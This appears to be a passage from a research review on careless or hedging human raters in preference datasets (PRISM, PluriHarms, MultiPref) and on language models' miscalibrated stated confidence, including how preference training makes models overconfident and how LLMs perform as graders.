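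Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their human labels with random ones, and the resulting reward model did as well on a standard test as one trained on the original labels. A model trained with half the labels random still learned something useful. This is good evidence that reward models can tolerate a fair amount of careless rating. But the random labels were spread evenly across the data, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when raters guess mostly on difficult topics.

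### Better labels

Separate "equally good" and "can't tell" buttons are easy to add and address the problem directly, provided that the training method treats the two answers differently. Raters may use "can't tell" to avoid work, and Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to use it only when they were truly confused. Discarding those answers also leaves few labels on difficult topics, so it would be better to send these pairs to someone who knows the subject.

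Raters can express a weak preference when they are asked how much better one response is than the other. Developers have used these ratings to train on soft labels, which are target probabilities such as 95 percent for "significantly better" and 75 percent for "slightly better". These correspond to reward gaps of 2.94 and 1.10, so a cautious rater who always says "slightly better" makes large gaps look small. Developers have also given strong preferences more weight in training, which reduces the influence of any topic on which raters hesitate.

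Afsharrad and colleagues' method learns the boundaries between answers instead of giving each answer a fixed value. When they shifted the labels by one level, performance hardly changed, because the boundaries moved too. This should help with raters who are equally cautious about everything, but one set of boundaries can't correct for raters who are cautious only about certain topics, such as tax law. The best version of the method had the highest overall score in seven of 12 combinations of test, dataset and language model, so it is not clearly better than the simpler alternatives in every setting.

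Developers can also show raters pairs that differ more in quality, though this helps only if the raters read the responses. Under one set of assumptions, Sun and colleagues calculate that raters choose the better response about 67 percent of the time, or 84 percent if the variance in quality between responses is ten times larger.

Another approach is to give less weight to unreliable annotators, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) propose. Repeating some questions to the same person is a fairer test of reliability than measuring their agreement with other raters, which penalises people with sincere but unusual tastes.

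Response times may also help, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer network can't always learn a new person's rewards from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves this. A more flexible network might not need response times. Careless raters are also fast, so a developer who relied on speed alone could mistake their guesses for strong preferences.

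## Audits of real preference and rating datasets

Open preference datasets contain many middle answers, but they rarely record why a rater gave one. Ties are common outside Chatbot Arena too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and 148 of 821 judgments (18 percent) were "about the same". The study had no separate "can't tell" button, so it is impossible to tell from the data how many of those judgments came from unsure raters.

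Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare the same 120 pairs of answers and excluded the one who agreed least with the rest. In 63 percent of disagreements between two of the remaining five, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. One person's tie may therefore mean much the same as another's "slightly better", and a model that uses a single tie threshold for everyone will estimate some raters' preferences incorrectly.

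### A heap at 50 that nobody has counted

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 68,371 ratings from almost 1,400 people who chatted with AI models. Raters moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The scores, plotted in an appendix, spike at 1, 50 and 100. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people not moving the slider.

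Unlike a survey respondent who types "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", a rater who skips a slider has not expressed anything, even doubt.

Apart from the three spikes, the scores are smooth, perhaps because raters could not see the numbers. Rounding is much more obvious in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), where crowd workers scored the relevance of documents from 0 to 100. Multiples of ten made up 60 percent of the scores, and the most common scores were 0 and 100, not 50.

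Nobody appears to have published a count of the exact 50s in PRISM or any other major preference dataset, or an estimate of how many are deliberate. Anyone could count them from the public ratings, but estimating how many are deliberate would require a record of whether each rater touched the slider.

PRISM raters show no clear sign of avoiding the ends of the scale. Most used a wide range of it when they rated the opening responses. They could still be compressing their scores, since there are no known correct scores to compare them with.

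### Raters who contradict themselves

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews. He concluded that they had no opinion on those issues and had answered anyway. Such answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, are uninformative but can fall anywhere on the scale.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that non-attitudes are common in the data used to train AI systems. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and called them inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They used two datasets, PRISM and one from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100.

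| Dataset | Similar pairs rated by one person | At least 15 points apart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% |

One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so one may have deserved a higher score. An appendix gives a very different count for the same similarity threshold: 43,933 pairs, 55 percent of them inconsistent. PRISM raters saw two to four responses to the same prompt at a time, so the larger pool probably includes pairs of different responses that raters were right to score differently.

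The paper seems to mix the two pools. It gives an average gap of 23.7 points for the PRISM pairs, but if only 136 of the 683 pairs were 15 or more points apart, those 136 would have to differ by more than 60 points on average to produce that figure. The 23.7-point average fits the larger pool much better, as does the claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on 56 percent of similar pairs.

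The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, they thought one request was more harmful. For example, one asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the request that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered worse. (The main text and an appendix define these categories differently, but only the appendix's definition is compatible with the total of 240.)

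Their stricter count is more useful. It includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between unequal ones, which leaves 78 cases, or 12 percent. The largest gap came from a rater who gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

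### Forty-four exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which one person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these into four categories.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion to report | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out | 14 | 33.1 |
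| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or the scale | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater has a real view that is not yet firm | 1 | 22.0 |

The greeting's scores of 10, 50 and 100 belong to the first category. The second includes a neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. The third includes a response that only repeated the user's question, to which one rater gave both a 47 and a 1.

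The 57 percent figure covers only repeated ratings that the researchers chose because the scores were far apart, so it isn't the share of all ratings, or even of all repeated ratings, that are non-attitudes. The researchers don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that the analysis can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The researchers also relied heavily on their own view of the content when assigning categories. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on such content as non-attitudes. Because they assigned the categories partly by content, a strong link between the two was almost guaranteed, yet they treat that link as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

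An untouched slider could explain some of the cases more simply. The paper gives nine PRISM examples, and four include a score of exactly 50, such as 100 and 50 for a polite reply to a thank-you. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two responses from the same model side by side. If the user had only said "thank you", the two could easily be identical. A rater who dragged one slider to 100 and left the other at 50 would appear to have contradicted themselves by 50 points without changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as separate occasions, but don't report how much time passed between them. If many were side by side, the differences in score are better evidence about the rating screen than about whether people have opinions.

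### Whether inconsistency changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by dividing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much the same number of that rater's scores would vary if picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than their scores in general. They treated raters with high ratios as inconsistent.

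An appendix describes the test behind the 18.6 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above or below 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent seems to add the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent, but only the 11 percent measures the effect of dropping inconsistent raters.

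Some of those reversals would happen whichever raters were dropped. If 55 of 100 raters call a request harmful and 45 do not, a random half of them will have the opposite majority more than one time in ten. PluriHarms has many close cases because Li and colleagues deliberately took 64 percent of the requests from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. A fair test would compare how many reversals come from keeping the consistent half with how many come from keeping random halves.

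The less consistent half also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6 to 7 points.

A pull toward the middle could produce a gap in this direction, though probably not such a large one. If a rater shrinks every score toward 50 by the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change, because both variances in it shrink equally. But saying 50 on random prompts raises the ratio. Suppose a rater's honest scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and two-thirds of the variance is within themes, for a ratio of 0.67. If the rater instead says 50 on a random 30 percent of prompts, the ratio rises to 0.77 and the average falls to 57, so the rater looks less consistent but only 3 points more lenient. Even saying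 50 every time would lower the average by only 10 points.

The real average scores make a bigger effect unlikely. Ghafouri and colleagues report average scores for the 14 requests in their seven pairs, and the mean of these is about 55. If that is typical of the dataset, a 13-point gap would put the less consistent half at roughly 50, so almost all of that half's answers would be hedges or guesses.

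The measure may also explain some of the gap, because it can make a stable rater look inconsistent. Suppose ten requests concern violence and ten milder ones fit no theme, and two raters score everything either 0 or 100. The strict rater gives 100 to nine of the violent requests and five of the others. The lenient rater gives 100 to five of the violent requests and one of the others. Their ratios are about 0.45 and 1.26, so the lenient rater looks far less consistent, even if both would give exactly the same scores again. The lenient rater's scores vary more within the theme because that person separates bad requests from worse ones.

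The audit doesn't show that the stricter raters were better judges of harm. It also doesn't test the effect on a trained system, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

### When informed people disagree

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, who can call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has three to five, who score each response from 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of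 HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

The researchers read samples of the split pairs and listed likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Two careful readers could disagree about which is better. In other pairs, the responses differed in formatting or answered different readings of a vague request. The researchers listed errors in a response as a reason in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases.

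Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because they inferred the reasons for disagreement instead of asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that a disagreement came from taste rather than from an annotator who read neither response.

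They then checked how reward models score split pairs. The table shows results for a model that learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores from the annotators' combined ratings.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average gap between the predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Preferred different responses | 1.22 |
| Preferred different responses significantly | 1.34 |

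The model therefore treats a strongly split pair more like a clear win than like a tie. Coin flips, by contrast, shrink the fitted gap. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small gap to identify strongly split pairs, but this worked slightly worse than guessing. This may be because people split strongly over very different responses, such as a refusal and a full answer, and those differences also produce large gaps in the predicted scores.

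As an alternative, they trained reward models to predict both the average opinion of a response and how much people's opinions of it would vary. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided raters and one other pair, the best versions identified the divisive pair about 62 percent of the time in MultiPref and 65 percent in HelpSteer2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The MultiPref version predicted which response people preferred as well as an ordinary reward model did, while the HelpSteer2 version did slightly worse.

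Later studies give mixed evidence on whether differences between individual raters are more than noise. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to each PluriHarms rater made that person's harm scores much easier to predict, which would not happen if the differences were random. However, the adapted models could also have learned a rater's habit of clicking near the middle. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind chats with new models. Participants liked a model trained on their own earlier ratings only marginally better than one trained on everybody's. Their earlier ratings may have been noisy, or their tastes may have changed or been much like other people's to begin with.

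### Whether weak preferences last

Few studies have raters judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The researchers decided that "slightly better" was too unreliable and kept only 291 clear preferences for their reward model. This was a big decision to base on 75 repeats, since a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance in a sample this small. The 75 pairs included none that the participant had first called "about the same", so the study doesn't show whether ties are stable.

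Even a precise figure of 68 percent would not show how many people were guessing. Leaving aside people who switched to a tie, 64 percent of judgments could have been coin flips and the rest perfectly stable. It's also possible that nobody flipped a coin and everyone picked the response they liked better 80 percent of the time, which gives the same figure because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model allows for honest error like that in the second case.

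Some instability may come from raters still working out what the scale means. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their earlier ones. But the two annotators' new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. If they had been answering at random, their new scores would not have agreed so well.

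Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats should catch people who answer at random, but someone who leaves every slider at 50 will pass. Catching that person also requires checking how often each annotator gives exactly the same score to different responses.

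## Language models' stated confidence on questions with known answers

On factual questions, researchers can compare a language model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Models usually give numbers near the top of the scale, even for many answers that are wrong, and rarely answer 50 as some survey respondents do.

### Three measures of confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in three ways. They can ask it to state the probability that its answer is right, which is its stated confidence. They can also look up the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer, since a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Or they can ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree.

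Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "Canberra" and 25 percent to "Sydney". If a program samples answers at those probabilities many times, about 70 percent of them will be "Canberra". But the model may write "95%" when asked how sure it is, because it generates that number as new text and nothing forces it to match the 70 percent. With long answers, the probability of one particular wording can also differ from the share of repeated answers that agree, since a model may have many ways to word the same answer.

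Researchers often score a model's stated confidence by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that writes 99 for every right answer and 98 for every wrong one scores 1.

Studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. These scores are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. In six of those 17 cases, all the samples agreed on the wrong answer.

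A larger study with harder questions found the opposite ranking. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gave multiple-choice tests to GPT-4o and three open models, which answered between 29 and 65 percent of the questions correctly. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100.

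Kumaran later showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This could happen if stated confidence and the choice both depended on the same mistaken evidence, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

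The measures can also differ widely in level. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. Since confidence can't exceed 100 percent, accuracy was at most 40 percent, so these questions were hard for the models. When the request was slightly reworded, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never gave a readable confidence number on three of five datasets.

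### Which numbers models write

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied the numbers models use to state their confidence. They gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Share of the three most common numbers | Multiples of 5 |
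|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 96.5% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 88.7% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Dai and Wang don't report how often each model wrote 50, but 50s probably made up less than 5 percent of the answers. The most common numbers were 90 or higher, and the middle 90 percent of a model's answers covered, on average, no more than about 12 points of the scale. The models were partly justified in rarely writing 50, because they got between 68 and 81 percent of the questions right. But GPT-5.2 was right only 85 percent of the time when it wrote 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 79 percent of the time when it wrote 100.

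Gemini's overall accuracy was 78 percent, so a stated confidence of 100 seems to have given almost no information about whether its answer was correct. But Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which would be impossible on a single test with those figures. The accuracy and AUROC are both averages over three tests, so they can only be compatible if a confidence of 100 was much more informative on some tests than on others.

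In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 31B stated 100 as its confidence in more than 98 percent of its answers on a test where every model got fewer than half of the questions right. These ratings are as uninformative as those of a survey respondent who always answers 50, and much worse calibrated.

Like people, the models give round numbers disproportionately often. Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, and 77 percent of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of 5, although only a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58 percent, and some answers fell well outside the scale, including 21 percent of those from Qwen3-30B. The models probably give multiples of 5 so often because numbers ending in 5 are more common in their training text than, say, numbers ending in 7.

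In every model tested, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the separation worse, because the models kept writing numbers near 100 instead of spreading their answers over the new range.

### Questions a model has no basis for answering

Survey respondents say 50 most often about things they know little about, so the fairest comparison would use questions that a model can't answer. No published study appears to have asked such questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted the exact 50s. The closest evidence suggests that a model would choose the top of the scale rather than the middle. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in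 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, but in 80 percent when it had to choose a number, usually the top score of 5.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models stated more confidence in facts they had made up than in correct answers. Their AUROCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stated confidence did much better in the studies by Dai and Wang and by Meyer and colleagues, so the reversal probably depends on the kind of question. When a model invents a plausible detail, its training data may contain nothing that contradicts it.

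In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. For each question, they presented all four options in turn, either as the model's own answer or as the user's, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right.

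| How the model expressed confidence | Extra confidence in "its own" answers, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A written percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Exactly one of the four options was right, so the four confidences should add up to 100 percent. Their average total was 198 to 315 percent for the model's own answers and 135 to 243 percent for the user's, depending on the method. A model would reach 200 percent by writing 50 for every option, or by writing 100 for two options and 0 for the others, so the total doesn't show whether the model was hedging or making confident mistakes.

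The researchers wrote most of the model's "own" answers into the conversation, so the model had not chosen them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer as likely to be right because they seem to have produced it. That inference would be sensible in an ordinary conversation, where a model usually gives the answer it finds most likely, but it is misleading in this experiment. Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is, which needs no retraining.

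### Moderate words for uncertainty

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) did find a pattern like central tendency bias in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer or an aurora. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

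GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for putting likelihood phrases in the right order, and its choices closely matched how experts use the same phrases. On certainty it scored only 0.37, and none of the nine models scored above 0.40. They all mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whether the estimates were tightly bunched or more spread out. Giving the models the key statistics directly did not help.

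The problem is smaller than the low scores suggest. The score penalises a model for leaving phrases unused, but "completely uncertain" didn't fit any of the lists. Even in the most scattered lists, the estimates typically lay within about 7 percentage points of their average, and in the tightest, within 1. When the researchers measured certainty by this spread instead of by the sample size behind the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Still, "highly certain" would have suited many of the lists better than "somewhat certain". The models were describing someone else's prediction, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that they overstate confidence in their own answers.

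### Choosing at given odds

Token probabilities are often extreme even when the right probability is close to 50 percent. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as one in which Tommy draws a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the next word is the marble's colour. That word should be "red" about half of the time, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent.

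The researchers told the chat models to match the odds in the text, then measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, with zero being a perfect match. Always choosing the more numerous colour gave an average distance of 0.47, and picking probabilities at random gave 0.27. In a summary of the results for six chat models, all six did worse than random picking, with distances from 0.40 to 0.50.

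An uninformative answer of 50 would often have been more accurate. If a bag holds 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the correct probabilities are 34 and 66 percent. Assigning 100 percent to the more common colour gives a distance of 0.48 from those probabilities, while an even split gives 0.22. The even split is closer whenever the more common colour makes up less than three-quarters of the bag.

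The research company Kensho, where Lovering works, repeated the test on newer models with 10,000 examples each and found no clear improvement (*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, 2025). GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured whichever colour the sentence mentioned first. GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2 but was also badly calibrated.

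Picking the more common colour is the best strategy for guessing right, so GPT-5.2's behaviour is a failure only if the task is to imitate a random draw. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would give a wrong number if asked for the chance of red. Kensho could read the probabilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they might do better with it on. Still, a program that relies on a model to choose fairly between two similar restaurants could send everyone to the same one.

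### Errors that resemble people's

Some older models made probability judgments with a pull toward the middle. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy or cold. By the rules of probability,

P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0.

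People's answers to such questions usually give a total above zero, and so did the models'. Shrinkage toward 50 explains why. Suppose the three chances are 30, 20 and 50 percent, and a model applies the shrinkage formula with a weight of 0.6 on its own estimate, as in the earlier example. It reports 38, 32 and 50, so the total is 20 points instead of zero. The explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour leads to the same formula.

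Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that always answered 50 would also break the rule. So would a model that answered 50 on a random share of questions. They asked each question five times, which helps to separate these explanations. The answers varied most when their average was near 50 and least when it was near 0 or 100. Random 50s would produce the opposite pattern, because changing an answer to 50 moves it much further from 90 than from 55. The results therefore look more like compression toward 50 than a cluster of answers at exactly 50. Larger models broke the rules less and showed less compression.

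In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement with model size. They gave 12 models ten classic questions about beliefs that people tend to get wrong in known ways, such as by ignoring how common something is. Each model answered each question 100 times.

| Model | Questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Rational answers on the test of being too sure | Rational answers on the test of overrating one's own score |
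|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four therefore avoided overconfidence at least half of the time, which seems to conflict with the later studies. But Bini and colleagues asked only one question per bias, and repeating it 100 times mostly measures how consistent a model's answers are. The questions also come from famous psychology papers, which were probably in the models' training data. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five of the ten right, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. All of these models are now well out of date.

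### Whether preference training teaches hedging

Training on human judgments would teach a model to hedge only if raters preferred responses that sound unsure. Avoiding the ends of a rating scale is a different kind of caution. For example, a rater who clicks "tie" when unsure shrinks the gap between the two responses' rewards, which weakens training but doesn't favour cautious answers over bold ones.

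Most of the evidence suggests that human raters and reward models prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who label preference data are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Lovering and colleagues summarise that work as showing that training on rewards makes models favour phrases like "I am certain" over "maybe". Also in 2024, Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite this as one cause of overconfidence.

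Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard ranking, by comparing plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model may reasonably prefer a plain right answer to a hedged right one, but it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five preferred the plain wrong answer. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity greatly reduced the bias, so it seems to be a fairly simple reaction to the wording.

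Models also seem to become more confident after further training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions and satisfy users. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 percent. The two right-hand columns are calculated from their counts.

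| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, after training | Error rate among near-certain answers, base | Error rate among near-certain answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors. This is partly because they were near-certain more often, including when they were right, so error rates are a fairer comparison. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5 percent of its near-certain answers, and only the base models met that standard. A measure of disagreement between repeated samples also stopped working as a warning sign after training. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which is barely better than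 guessing.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves rather than to the chat format, the markers that show whose turn it is. Their own figures only partly support this. In a separate test of three models, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in near-certain errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85 percent for LLaMA-3-8B. The format mattered much less in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where training widened the average gap between token probabilities and accuracy by 13.1 percentage points and the chat format widened it by another 2.7.

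Neither comparison isolates preference training, because developers usually first train a model to imitate example answers. Huang and colleagues followed one LLaMA model through both stages. Imitation concentrated probability on fewer tokens, and preference training then widened the lead of the most probable token, even when that token was wrong. When they limited how far this lead could grow during direct preference optimisation, near-certain errors fell by up to 35 percent compared with the ordinary method. This is good evidence that preference training adds to the problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a small model's token probabilities became steadily more concentrated as it trained against a reward model.

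Concentrated token probabilities don't rule out hedged language, since a model can assign nearly all its probability to the words "I'm not sure". The confidence percentages that models wrote in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study are therefore more relevant. In all six open models, these percentages were less well calibrated after training. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 17 to 41 percentage points.

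Preference training could still teach hedging if the preferred answers in the data hedged more. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer hedged more. After training, the correlation between how much more one answer hedged than another and how much higher it scored rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and often contained exclamation marks, so hedging may not have been the only cause of the increase.

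A similar effect may explain the moderate phrases that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues observed, but they did not compare models before and after preference training. They also suggest that some caution may be appropriate when the subject is cancer or a flood. A model that is overconfident about trivia could still hedge when it forecasts real events, or avoid the ends of the scale when it grades essays, because different instructions and examples may have shaped its answers on those tasks.

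## Language models as graders on a rating scale

Developers often use language models to grade other models' responses, and some schools and clinics are trying them as graders of essays and medical tests. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such graders avoid the ends of a scale. In that study, four models scored drawings of clocks.

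In the clock-drawing test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A trained scorer grades the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). Zhang and colleagues took 597 drawings from a US study of people aged 65 and over, with 100 drawings for each human score except 0, which had 97. They gave the language models each drawing and a short description of all six scores. For comparison, they trained image models on other drawings from the same study.

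| Grader | Average error (points) | Within one point of the human score | Human 4s and 5s that it also scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Best image model | 0.52 | 91% | 85% |

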